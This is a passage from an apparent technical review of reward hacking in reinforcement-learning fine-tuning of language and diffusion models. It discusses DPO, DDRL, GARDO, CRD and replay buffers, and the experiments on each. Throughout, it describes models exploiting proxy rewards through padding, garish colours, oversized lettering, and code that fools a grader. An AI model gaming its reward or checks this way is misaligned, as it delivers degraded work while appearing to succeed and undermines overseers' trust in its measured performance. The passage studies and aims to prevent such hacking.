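where $r_{\text{DPO}}$ is the reward implied by the offline comparisons and $\hat r$ is the online proxy. A higher $\beta$ weakens whatever the offline stage taught and leaves the online term unchanged. Suppose raters disliked padding, so that padded answers score 2 points lower in $r_{\text{DPO}}$. DPO cuts the odds of padding by a factor of about 630 at $\beta=0.310$ but only 2.3 at $\beta=2.379$. If the online reward model then overrates padding on mathematics questions, the conservative checkpoint has a large head start towards the exploit. With raters who liked padding, the effect would be reversed and conservatism would help. On this account there is no general law in either direction, and the outcome depends on whether the offline data discourage the exploits that the online reward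 model invites.

An experiment could settle the matter by varying the DPO $\beta$ and the online penalty separately. It would combine at least five values of $\beta$, going down to the more usual 0.05, with two or three fixed online penalties, and run several seeds of each combination plus a control with no DPO stage. It would then compare runs at equal proxy reward by their plain accuracy on questions kept out of training. (Sahoo and colleagues drew their online training prompts from the GSM8K test set.) If accuracy at a given proxy reward falls as $\beta$ rises while the online penalty stays fixed, the paradox is real. Counting how often each checkpoint produces the eventual exploit before online training starts would show whether a head start on the exploit causes the paradox.

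## Experiments that add data to online training

Developers can also keep using a dataset during online training, instead of only before it. OpenAI did this with a language model in 2022, though not to prevent reward hacking. A much larger test in 2025, using video models, directly targeted reward hacking.

### Early mixes in language models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with PPO, a learned reward and a reverse-KL penalty. The policy followed instructions better but lost ground on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, therefore added a loss on pretraining text. Their training maximises

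$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The last term makes passages $z$ from the pretraining corpus more likely. It greatly reduced the drops in performance on the standard tests, worked better than a larger KL weight, and did not lower raters' opinion of the answers. The term was a remedy for forgetting and may not prevent reward hacking. A summariser trained on this mix could pad every summary and still assign roughly the same probability to web pages and books as before, because the corpus contains few examples of the task that the reward model grades.

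*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang and Zhan, 2024) lets rollouts start partway through a response from the preference dataset, as well as from the bare prompt, and the policy writes the rest. The policy therefore trains on continuing text that raters liked, including text it would rarely have generated by itself. Chang and Zhan prove that the method learns to do at least as well as any policy that the dataset covers. On Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred its outputs to those of PPO and DPO. However, the method does not penalise exploits. If a person wrote the first forty words of a summary, the policy can still pad the remainder, and the reward model will still score it too highly.

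HyPO uses fresh rollouts only for its KL penalty, so they don't need scores. Song and colleagues contrast this with iterative methods that also train on fresh rollouts but need a separate reward model to label them. In their experiments, HyPO outperformed plain DPO, and one HyPO model won 46.4% of its comparisons, with a spread of 2.4 points.

None of these three studies measured reward hacking directly. Each used a judge from outside the training loop (people for InstructGPT, GPT-4 for the summaries in the other two), which many studies don't do. But they compared policies after training, when a higher win rate could result from fewer exploits or just faster learning.

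Tracking a gold reward through training would tell us more, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does this, following the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model, based on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 57,000 comparisons and then used to relabel 30,000 more examples for the proxy models. The policy was Alpaca-7B. The method, BSPO, lowers the estimated value of text that the reward model's training data do not support and leaves other estimates unchanged. Most of the baselines overoptimised, while BSPO reached the highest gold reward. This is decent evidence that keeping a language model within the range of the data helps. However, BSPO uses the data to adjust value estimates rather than to add an imitation loss to each update, so we can't infer that mixing in a supervised loss would have the same effect.

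### The case against a penalty on the policy's own samples

The main test of an added data loss is DDRL, the method of Ye and colleagues whose theorem appeared earlier. It starts from the complaint, described there, that a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples is unreliable where the reference model had little training. At each denoising step the network predicts a mean $\mu(x_t)$ for the next state, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The reverse KL between the policy and the reference model is then

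$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\frac{\|\mu_\theta(x_t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

Suppose the reward model scores grain as fine detail, and the policy has drifted into states with heavy grain. The reference model's predictions are unreliable in those states. If it predicts that the grain will stay, its prediction nearly matches the policy's, and the penalty for that step is close to zero.

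Ye and colleagues add that small differences at each step can accumulate into a large shift. This part of their argument is weaker, because the penalty also adds up over the steps, and the sum is never smaller than the reverse KL between the finished videos. Accumulated drift from the reference model therefore shows up in the penalty. Drift from real videos can still go undetected in regions where the reference model no longer resembles them.

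The evidence for the diagnosis is the run mentioned earlier, in which noise textures spread although the measured KL had stabilised. That run used a penalty weight of 0.1, ten times the value the team later chose for its comparisons. The result fits the diagnosis, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation. A policy can keep changing while staying at the same distance from its reference, and even an accurate reverse KL does not rule out exploits, as the formula for the optimum showed. To distinguish the two explanations, an experiment could retrain the reference model on grainy states and check whether the penalty then starts to work.

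### DDRL step by step

One iteration of DDRL on video goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a prompt $c$ and, from the dataset, a video $\tilde x_0$ that belongs to that prompt.
2. The policy generates $N=8$ rollouts for $c$, and the trainer keeps their intermediate states $x_t^n$. The reward model scores the finished videos.
3. The trainer computes each rollout's advantage, $A^n=(r^n-\text{mean})/(\beta\cdot\text{std})$. This is the GRPO advantage divided by $\beta$.
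4. The trainer goes through a chosen subset of the denoising steps, 10 out of 20 in the video runs.
5. At each of these steps it adds noise $\epsilon^n$ to the dataset video until the video is as noisy as a rollout would be at that step. It draws different noise for each rollout.
6. It computes the loss

$$L_t^n=\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t^n,t,c)-\epsilon^n\|^2-A^n\log p_\theta(x_t^n\mid x_{t+1}^n,c)$$

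7. After all steps and rollouts, it adds up the gradients and updates the weights once.

(The printed algorithm omits the square in the loss, but the diffusion loss it stands for has one.)

The left term measures how badly the policy recovers the noise that the trainer added to a real video. The right term makes the denoising steps of well-scored rollouts more likely and those of poorly scored ones less likely. With $\beta=0.01$, a rollout one standard deviation above its group's mean has an advantage of 100, so a small $\beta$ weights the reward heavily relative to the data.

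The method omits the usual clipped importance weights because it uses each batch of rollouts for only one update. It also doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory, an advantage that NVIDIA stresses in its summary of the work. If developers lack a suitable dataset, they can generate one with the reference model before training and then unload the model.

The anchor works because the policy uses the same weights to generate videos and to denoise real ones. If it learns to oversaturate everything, it will also shift real videos towards oversaturated colours when it denoises them, which raises the left term. Training therefore doesn't need oversaturated videos marked as bad.

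### The Cosmos experiments

Ye and colleagues trained 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's model for generating physically plausible video. Each starting model was made by merging several models fine-tuned on good videos of different kinds, such as people, robots and driving. DDRL drew its examples from the same fine-tuning data. The videos have 93 frames and last just under six seconds. Half the prompts were text only, and the rest also included an opening image.

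The experiments used two reward models. VideoAlign averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. VBench averages five scores, including motion smoothness and background consistency. The experiments took about a million GPU hours in all.

The baselines were DanceGRPO, which has no KL penalty and starts all rollouts for a prompt from the same noise, and Flow-GRPO with its reverse-KL penalty. After 128 iterations, the VideoAlign rewards on a separate set of 1,044 prompts were these:

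| Setting | Before RL | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, text to video | 0.408 | 0.715 | 0.408 | 0.604 |
| 2B, image to video | 0.079 | 0.254 | 0.069 | 0.177 |
| 14B, text to video | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.555 |
| 14B, image to video | 0.058 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.134 |

To measure the true reward, fifteen people compared pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one. DDRL's videos won more votes than they lost against the untrained model and both baselines, for both model sizes, both tasks and both reward models. These 24 comparisons used about 9,600 votes, or roughly 400 each if they were evenly spread. The paper reports the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. With 400 votes, chance could explain a difference of less than about 10 points in a single comparison, but it is very unlikely to explain why all 24 favored DDRL.

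Half of the voters were authors of the paper. Hiding the labels does less to prevent bias in their votes than in outsiders' votes, because someone who has spent months looking at DanceGRPO's images can probably recognise their garish colours.

DanceGRPO's result looks like hacking. It reached the highest VideoAlign reward on the 2B text-to-video task, but the text-alignment component fell from 1.69 to 1.50 while visual and motion quality rose steeply. Ye and colleagues say that only DDRL raised all three components. That is true of the 2B model, but on the 14B model Flow-GRPO also raised all three in both tasks.

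On the 2B model, where Flow-GRPO lost, its reward didn't rise at all, so by the usual definition it hadn't hacked the reward at this stopping point. It either failed to learn or damaged the videos without changing the score. It also trained on rollouts with 10 denoising steps, while the other two methods used 20 and all test videos used 35. That difference could account for some of the blur that Ye and colleagues observed in Flow-GRPO's videos.

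### Two sets of votes that seem to disagree

In an earlier vote in the same paper, people compared each trained 2B model directly with the untrained one. They preferred the untrained model to both baselines, even though these had raised the reward, but they preferred DDRL to the untrained model. In the main comparison, however, the margins in some settings suggest that a baseline would beat the untrained model.

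The stopping points explain most of this. The earlier vote used models trained for 256 iterations. The baselines had hacked the reward so badly by then that Ye and colleagues halved the training for the main comparison and generated the test videos from a running average of the weights, which smooths out late changes. They used more than 15% of their computation to tune the baselines, and chose a penalty weight of 0.01 for Flow-GRPO after trying 0.001 to 0.1. That value avoided the worst artefacts but, in their words, ended up "stifling legitimate reward growth". Even this did not prevent hacking in the 14B model, so they also cut the learning rate for every method from $10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-6}$.

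The two votes look like points on the rise-and-fall curve from Gao and colleagues, one near the peak and one well past it. The main comparison is therefore fairer, because it compares DDRL with checkpoints closer to the baselines' best.

Every vote in the main comparison is between DDRL and another model. None compares a baseline directly with the untrained model, so any ranking of those two is only an inference. If DDRL beat the untrained model by 20 points and a baseline by 10, it wouldn't follow that the baseline beats the untrained model by 10, because people may prefer DDRL to the untrained model for its motion and to the baseline for its colours.

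### Longer training, synthetic data and a single stage

Doubling DDRL's training to 256 iterations raised the 2B text-to-video reward from 0.604 to 0.627, and further votes showed no loss of quality. This is probably DDRL's best single result on video, because the baselines had collapsed by that point. The reward was levelling off, however, since the first 128 iterations added 0.196 and the next 128 added only 0.023.

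Computing the data loss at every chosen step nearly doubles the number of network evaluations. A variant that needs fewer evaluations computes it once per rollout, at a random step. Ye and colleagues describe this variant as equally effective, and on text to video it was, with a reward of 0.636. On image to video, however, its reward after 256 iterations was 0.143 instead of 0.180, a loss of more than a third of the improvement.

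For a test without real data, the team trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text and anchored it to images it had generated before this training. They chose checkpoints with similar text accuracy, so this test is close to a comparison at equal proxy reward.

| Method | Text accuracy | Votes relative to DDRL | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.566 | not given | 1.13 |
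| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 | 1.03 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 | 1.14 |

The baselines simplified their pictures and enlarged the lettering, much as Flow-GRPO did in the GDRO study. DDRL kept the original style and realism. The synthetic pictures often had garbled text, but they also had the detailed backgrounds that the baselines lost.

The model, the task and the reward all changed along with the data, so this is not a controlled comparison of real and synthetic data. A controlled comparison would require training the same video model once with real videos and once with videos it generated.

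DDRL may also remove the need for a separate supervised fine-tuning stage. Ye and colleagues compared 20,000 iterations of supervised fine-tuning followed by DDRL with DDRL applied directly to the pretrained model. The direct route gave similar rewards and a slightly lower diffusion loss (0.119 against 0.121), although rollouts still used the most compute. DDRL trains on both the reward and the diffusion loss, so neither measure could reveal hacking, and the comparison included no human votes. The paper also suggests that outputs are mostly hacked once the diffusion loss on data has risen by more than 10%. This rule may help detect hacking in DanceGRPO, but it can't show that DDRL avoids hacking, because DDRL minimises that loss directly.

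NVIDIA later used the method in a product, Cosmos-Predict2.5. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, Ali, Fidler and colleagues (2025) report using reinforcement learning to train it, and Ye and colleagues say the released models are checkpoints trained with DDRL. The method is therefore practical at scale, though the release adds no new evidence about reward hacking.

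### GARDO: penalising only suspicious samples

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested an improved penalty on the policy's own samples, using the same image model. They argue that a KL penalty is necessary only for samples whose reward is spurious, and they look for those samples by comparing the proxy with an aesthetics scorer and ImageReward. If penalties on the policy's own samples were the underlying problem, this improvement shouldn't help much.

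Each picture's uncertainty score is the share of the batch it beats on the proxy reward minus the average share it beats on the two other scorers. If a picture beats 95% of the batch on text, the proxy reward, but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, its uncertainty score is $0.95-0.25=0.70$. A picture that does well on all three scorers has an uncertainty score near zero. The trainer applies the KL penalty only to the pictures with the highest uncertainty, about 10% of the batch.

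GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of updates if it has not done so by then. (The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as a moving average, but He and colleagues use hard resets.) It also multiplies positive advantages by a measure of how much an image differs from the others in its group. Finally, it does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because this magnifies meaningless differences when all the rewards are close.

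The results below are from after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which checks objects and their positions. Neither of the two preference models, PickScore and HPSv3, was used in training.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
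| Same, with a penalty on every sample | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity component | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

At the same proxy reward of 0.95, GARDO recovers most of the held-out quality that plain GRPO loses, though its HPSv3 score stays below the untrained model's. The selective penalty and the resets together account for most of the gain in HPSv3, and the diversity component accounts for the rest, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the selective penalty from that of the resets. It also doesn't show whether GARDO preserves more held-out quality than an ordinary penalty at the same proxy reward, because the run with the ordinary penalty stopped at 0.81, with higher held-out scores.

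The GARDO paper includes one measure of real improvement that doesn't depend on a preference model. Models were trained on prompts for one to nine objects, then tested on prompts for ten. The untrained model produced ten objects 1% of the time, GRPO without a penalty 28%, GRPO with a strong penalty 9%, and GARDO 38%. A uniform penalty can therefore hold back abilities that developers want.

As the theory predicts, each reset allows another round of drift. In the text-rendering task, GARDO's accuracy rose from 0.92 at step 600 to 0.96 at step 1,400, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31. The decline is slight, but it would take a much longer run to show whether it stops. The main results also include no human votes.

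### Centered Reward Distillation: a better reference model

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, instead keep a fixed reference model and improve its quality. Their method, CRD, trains the policy so that its implicit reward, measured against a slowly moving copy of the policy, matches the actual reward. Within each prompt's group, CRD subtracts a weighted mean from both rewards, which cancels the unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$, much as in DPO.

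Because the copy moves, the policy could drift anywhere over time. CRD therefore adds a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, again on pictures that the policy's own recent weights produced. The new element is guidance, the usual practice of running an image generator with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference, which gives sharper pictures that follow the prompt more closely. CRD trains its policy without guidance for speed, but the penalty pulls the policy towards the guided pretrained model because the unguided one would be a poor reference. Without any reward, this penalty would teach the policy to imitate guided pictures.

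CRD also multiplies each picture's penalty by its raw reward, scaled from 0 to 1. A picture with a text accuracy of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty, so the policy can change quickly while it is still bad at the task but is more restricted on high-scoring pictures. GARDO penalizes only pictures on which the scorers disagree, whereas CRD penalizes all successful pictures, whether or not their success is genuine.

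This kind of training depends heavily on the penalty. DiffusionNFT, a related method, reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but its average ImageReward dropped from 0.87 to −0.81. CRD reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept ImageReward at 0.87. When Zhu and colleagues let CRD's moving copy follow the policy too quickly, the KL from the pretrained model became unstable and the pictures collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. Increasing the weight on the fixed penalty made the pictures look better but slowed learning.

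### Where DDRL's gain comes from

DDRL could owe its success to slower learning, to good data, or to measuring the anchor on samples that the policy didn't produce.

Slower learning certainly explains part of the 2B results. DanceGRPO gained 0.307 on text to video while DDRL gained 0.196, so it must have passed DDRL's final reward well before iteration 128, but nobody held a vote on that earlier checkpoint. *iADD* (2026) uses a more careful design, comparing the diversity of image models at a fixed reward of 0.38 and then their reward at a fixed diversity. In that comparison, a KL penalty made training more robust against hacking but did not match the paper's own method run without a KL penalty.

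*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a penalty that limited reward hacking almost entirely by slowing learning. A language model trained on coding tasks with unregularised reinforcement learning learned to exploit the grader, and hacked 49.8% of the time under the training prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty also prevented most of the useful learning.

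Slow reward growth can't explain DDRL's result on the 14B text-to-video task, where it had a higher VideoAlign reward than either baseline and voters still preferred its videos. In the image test, DDRL achieved 92% of Flow-GRPO's gain in text accuracy and won the vote by 22 points. The remaining difference in accuracy seems too small to explain that margin, but the learning rate may also have affected the comparison. Ye and colleagues lowered it to a third of Flow-GRPO's usual value because DDRL was more stable that way, and it is unclear whether the baselines had the same benefit.

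Good data are harder to rule out as the cause of the improvement on video. The starting model was a merger of fine-tuned models, which can dilute what each had learned, so some further training on the same excellent videos might have pleased voters without any reward. The votes did not include a model trained that way. However, the amount of data was small. With 16 prompts per iteration, 128 iterations use at most 2,048 videos, far fewer than an ordinary fine-tuning run. The image test is more informative because its anchor data came from the untrained model and could hardly teach it anything new. DDRL's held-out scores on images ended up level with the untrained model's, while on video voters preferred DDRL to the untrained model. I think the anchor preserves quality and the reward improves it, perhaps with some help from real videos.

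That leaves the samples themselves. The image test changed the penalty from a reverse KL on the policy's own pictures to a forward KL on the reference model's pictures, and quality held up much better. This supports Ye and colleagues, but their claim that on-policy regularisation is the primary cause of hacking in diffusion models goes too far. GARDO and CRD both compute their penalties on the policy's pictures, and both kept held-out scores close to the untrained model's on the same text-rendering task:

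| Method | Text accuracy before | Text accuracy after | Change in PickScore | Change in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRL | 0.566 | 0.823 | 0.0% | +0.01 |
| Flow-GRPO, in the DDRL experiments | 0.566 | 0.845 | −1.2% | −0.10 |
| GARDO, step 600 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.0% | +0.09 |
| CRD | 0.59 | 0.92 | +0.3% | 0.00 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty, in the CRD comparison | 0.59 | 0.92 | +0.4% | +0.08 |

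These rows come from different test prompts, and GARDO uses ImageReward to select the samples it penalises, so small differences mean little. The two Flow-GRPO rows seem to conflict. Flow-GRPO worsened the held-out scores at a text accuracy of 0.845 in the DDRL experiments, but reached 0.92 with no measurable damage to these scores in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. Either voters notice damage that the scores don't measure, or an ordinary reverse-KL penalty works better with settings other than those Ye and colleagues used. A blind vote among DDRL, GARDO, CRD and a well-tuned Flow-GRPO at the same text accuracy would show which explanation is right.

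In their survey, Liu and colleagues conclude from DDRL's scale that data regularisation is critical for preventing hacking in large training runs. The 14B results don't support so strong a claim, since Flow-GRPO improved every VideoAlign component at that size without any added data.

DDRL's success may also depend on the kind of exploit. Garish colours, blur and oversized lettering affect nearly every output, so they displace ordinary outputs and the data loss rises. A separate kind of bad video would add 2.3 nats to the forward KL if it made up 90% of the outputs for a prompt, but only 0.01 nats at 1%. The data loss would therefore barely penalise a rare fault until it had spread. The votes would probably not reveal it either, because a fault in 1% of videos would appear in about four of 400 comparisons.

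## Experiments that reuse older rollouts

Using a policy's earlier rollouts as an anchor takes little extra compute, because training has already generated and scored them. But among the main studies that reuse rollouts, only *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tracked a gold reward.

### Asynchronous training and replay buffers

In synchronous training, generation and learning alternate, and part of the hardware often sits idle. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate processors. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' version, the policy generates the next batch while the trainer learns from the previous one, so the rollouts are one update old. Other systems send new weights to the generating processors only once every $S$ updates, so the age of the rollouts grows from 0 updates right after a transfer to $S-1$ just before the next.

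A replay buffer keeps rollouts for longer. The trainer stores each rollout with its advantage and with the probability that the policy gave each token at the time. Later batches take some of their rollouts from this store, and the trainer discards stored rollouts once the buffer is full or they pass an age limit. The recorded probabilities are the denominators of the importance weights. (The reward model can also become outdated as the policy moves away from its training data, but that is a separate problem.)

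### One exploit among 1,000 rollouts

In an invented example, an exploit has a probability of 0.001 under the old policy that filled the buffer and 0.2 under the current policy. About 1 in 1,000 stored rollouts would then contain the exploit, compared with about 200 in 1,000 fresh ones. If every rollout with the exploit has the same positive advantage, the push towards the exploit is proportional to the number of those rollouts multiplied by their weight.

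| Rollouts | Exploits | Weight of each | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Old, exact importance weight | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Old, weight truncated at 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Old, no correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old, PPO clipping | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The exact weight restores the full push, but only on average. The store has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the push is zero, and if it contains two, the push is 400. Truncation lowers every weight above a cap to the cap, which makes updates less erratic but here leaves only a hundredth of the push.

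Old samples therefore restrain an exploit only where the correction is incomplete, and only temporarily. If the buffer holds the last ten batches, then ten updates after the exploit reaches 20% of rollouts, every stored rollout comes from a policy that already produced it about that often. From then on, the buffer reinforces the exploit much as fresh data would.

Most replay buffers supply only part of each batch. If half of the 1,000 rollouts are fresh, those 500 contain about 100 exploits, so the update still pushes the policy toward the exploit at least half as strongly as it would without replay. Replay might then delay the exploit but wouldn't prevent it.

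### Clipping with positive and negative advantages

PPO and GRPO don't simply cap the weight. For a sample with importance weight $\rho$ and advantage $A$, they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

When the advantage is positive, the sample stops contributing once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, which is why the stored exploit has no push in the table. Below that limit, the sample contributes with weight $\rho$, even if $\rho$ is far below 0.8. Training on a good summary that the policy has nearly stopped writing can therefore still make the policy more likely to write it, though the effect is weak.

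When the advantage is negative, clipping removes a sample's contribution once $\rho$ falls below 0.8, so an ordinary summary that scored below its group's average can't lose much more probability until the trainer refreshes the buffer. Clipping doesn't limit the weight when $\rho$ is above 0.8. Suppose a developer repairs the reward model and rescores the buffer, so that the exploit now has a negative advantage. Clipping leaves the exploit's weight at 200, which gives the full average push against it. Truncating the weight at 2 would leave only a hundredth of that push, so truncation slows the removal of an exploit as much as its spread.

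Trainers usually compute $\rho$ for each token separately, which makes the limit much looser. If the exploit is 100 tokens long and its 200-fold rise is spread evenly over them, each token is 1.05 times as likely as before. No token reaches the limit, so the stored exploit counts about as much as a fresh one. The old data still do little to reinforce the exploit, but only because they contain few examples of it. If the whole rise comes from a single token, such as the one that starts a repetition, clipping removes that token's contribution and leaves the rest.

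### The experiment with a gold reward

Noukhovitch and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' gold-model design to Reddit summaries, using a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters. They measured true reward as the share of summaries that this model preferred to human-written ones.

To control staleness, the researchers generated $N$ mini-batches of rollouts at a time and made one update on each before generating more. At $N=1$, every update used fresh rollouts. At $N=64$, the last update in each round used rollouts that were 63 updates old, and since training lasted 256 updates, the policy generated data only four times. The policy and the reward model each had 410 million parameters.

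With PPO, the gold win rate was highest at $N=1$, nearly as high at $N=2$, and lower as $N$ grew further. However, when win rate was plotted against drift from the initial policy, all values of $N$ fell on roughly the same curve. Stale runs had not moved as far along it, so staleness acted like early stopping.

Clipping would produce this kind of slowdown. If the trainer used the common limit of 1.2, four rounds would let a token's probability rise by a factor of roughly $1.2^4$, or about 2. With fresh data in every update, the limit is reset relative to the current policy 256 times.

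This is the most direct evidence on whether stale rollouts prevent hacking, and it suggests that they don't. However, there may have been little hacking to prevent, since all the PPO runs also used a KL penalty and the paper describes no late fall in the fresh run's gold win rate. The researchers also measured drift only approximately, using the initial model's perplexity on the policy's summaries instead of KL divergence. Perplexity rises as the summaries become less likely under the initial model but, unlike KL, doesn't rise when a policy merely becomes less varied. *BAPO* (2025) reports that in GRPO, entropy fell faster as data grew staler. If the same happened in these summary runs, the stale runs had drifted further than their perplexity suggests, and a comparison using KL would be less favourable to them.

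Making two or three updates on each batch of rollouts instead of one made policies of all sizes drift further to reach a given win rate, whereas an anchor should reduce that drift. The smaller policies did get a higher win rate from the same number of samples.

### Other losses and larger models

Online DPO was more robust to stale data than PPO. For each prompt, the policy generates two summaries, the reward model ranks them, and the trainer applies the DPO loss to the pair. PPO was the best method on fresh data, but at $N=4$ online DPO had a higher win rate and less drift, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned reasonably well. PPO and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, both lost much of their performance.

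Noukhovitch and colleagues also tried imitating the better of the two summaries for each prompt. That method got worse as the samples got older too, so having two summaries per prompt doesn't explain DPO's advantage. They suggest that the contrast between the summaries helps. Another likely reason is that the DPO loss compares the policy with the initial model, regardless of which policy wrote the pair, so it doesn't need an importance weight for old samples.

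They then varied the sizes of the policy and the reward model separately, using online DPO. Larger policies tolerated staleness better. With 410 million parameters, the runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best results, while with 2.8 billion even the run at $N=64$ ended close to them. With a larger reward model, policies reached the same gold win rate with less drift, so they overoptimized less, but they tolerated stale data no better. In these experiments, older data slowed training without reducing overoptimization.

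Delaying samples by a single update did no visible harm. 8-billion-parameter chatbots trained with synchronous and asynchronous online DPO both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. GPT-4o judged these comparisons and had also labelled the reward model's training data, so the win rates can't be used to detect GPT-4o's own biases. Average response length grew from 198 tokens to 286 in the synchronous run and 291 in the asynchronous one, compared with 180 for the human answers. The one-update delay therefore didn't limit the growth in length, some of which may have been padding.

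### How much staleness training tolerates

Most other studies of stale rollouts train models on reasoning problems with answers that a program can check. They measure accuracy, speed and stability, but not reward hacking. Their results show how long old samples remain usable for training, which limits how strongly those samples could hold a model to its earlier behavior.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, took half of each batch from a buffer of 256 or 512 questions and their rollouts. At most 256 new questions entered the buffer at each training step, so the larger buffer went back at least two steps, or 16 gradient updates. They clipped the importance weight relative to the policy that produced the rollout. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replay cut training time by about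 20% without lowering accuracy.

Replay did less well in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary GRPO with three kinds of replay over 200 steps of training on mathematics problems. None of the three reused rollouts more than ten steps old. Two drew each batch from a pool of fresh and stored rollouts, one at random and the other favouring questions that the policy answered correctly only some of the time. The third, the paper's own method, kept all the fresh rollouts and added half as many stored ones, favouring those with large advantages. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model in percent, averaged over five benchmarks and three runs.

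| Method | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no replay | 27.8 | 42.0 |
| Random replay | 26.9 | 43.3 |
| Replay favouring mixed results | 26.0 | 42.5 |
| Replay favouring large advantages | 29.4 | 48.9 |

The spread between runs of the winning method was 2.3 points, larger than its lead in accuracy, so the gain in problems solved at least once is more reliable. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain in average accuracy.

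The age limit also affected the results. In tests of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting, accuracy was 16.5% with a limit of one step, 16.6% with ten and 15.3% with sixty, compared with 15.8% without replay. The share of problems solved at least once peaked at 32.4% with a limit of ten steps and fell to 27.3% with a limit of thirty, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Even with the sixty-step limit, clipping affected less than 1% of the importance weights for replayed rollouts. This fits the calculation above, in which a whole output changes a lot while every token stays within the clipping limit.

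Other work puts the limit on rollout age much higher. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) argues that rollouts stay useful far beyond the usual range if the trainer deals with the instability they cause, and reports faster training with equal or better accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Zheng, Zhao and Chen studied a similar question in *Prosperity Before Collapse* (2025) and introduced M2PO, a method that has since served as a strong baseline for stale data. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a newer method beat M2PO by 1.4 points in the more off-policy of two additional tests, while GRPO did poorly when the data were far from the current policy.

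These methods are designed to learn as much from old rollouts as from fresh ones. The better they do this, the less the old rollouts limit reward hacking.

### Replay buffers may favour exploits

Two common design choices in replay buffers could even help an exploit spread. This is an inference. Neither study looked for exploits, and Yoo and colleagues say they did not study learned reward models.

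Yoo and colleagues sample stored rollouts in proportion to the square root of the size of their advantage. In the earlier group of eight summaries, the one padded summary had an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so the buffer would replay the padded summary 2.6 times as often as any one of the others. The padded summary would also keep its advantage of +2.65 from when padding was rare, even if half the group was padded by the time of the replay and a new padded summary would get only +1. When rewards are accurate, this rule preserves rare correct solutions to hard problems, but it would also preserve a rare wrong answer that fools the checker on a hard problem.

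Both groups also discard questions on which every rollout got the same reward, because these provide no learning signal. Once every rollout for a question uses an exploit and gets the same reward, new rollouts for that question no longer enter the buffer. The remaining ones date from when only some rollouts used the exploit, and those scored higher than the rest. An age limit at least removes these older rollouts eventually.

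### Staleness, learning rate and collapse

A rollout's age in updates is by itself a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because larger updates move it further. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, therefore varied the learning rate $\eta$ together with the interval $S$ between transfers of new weights to the generating processors. They ran these sweeps on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, with some additional runs on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

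The largest stable learning rate $\eta$ was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so doubling the interval $S$ roughly halved it. Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. As a hypothetical example, if a run collapsed after 500 updates at $\eta=2\times10^{-6}$, a run at half that rate would last about 1,000 updates, unless the lower rate made it stable.

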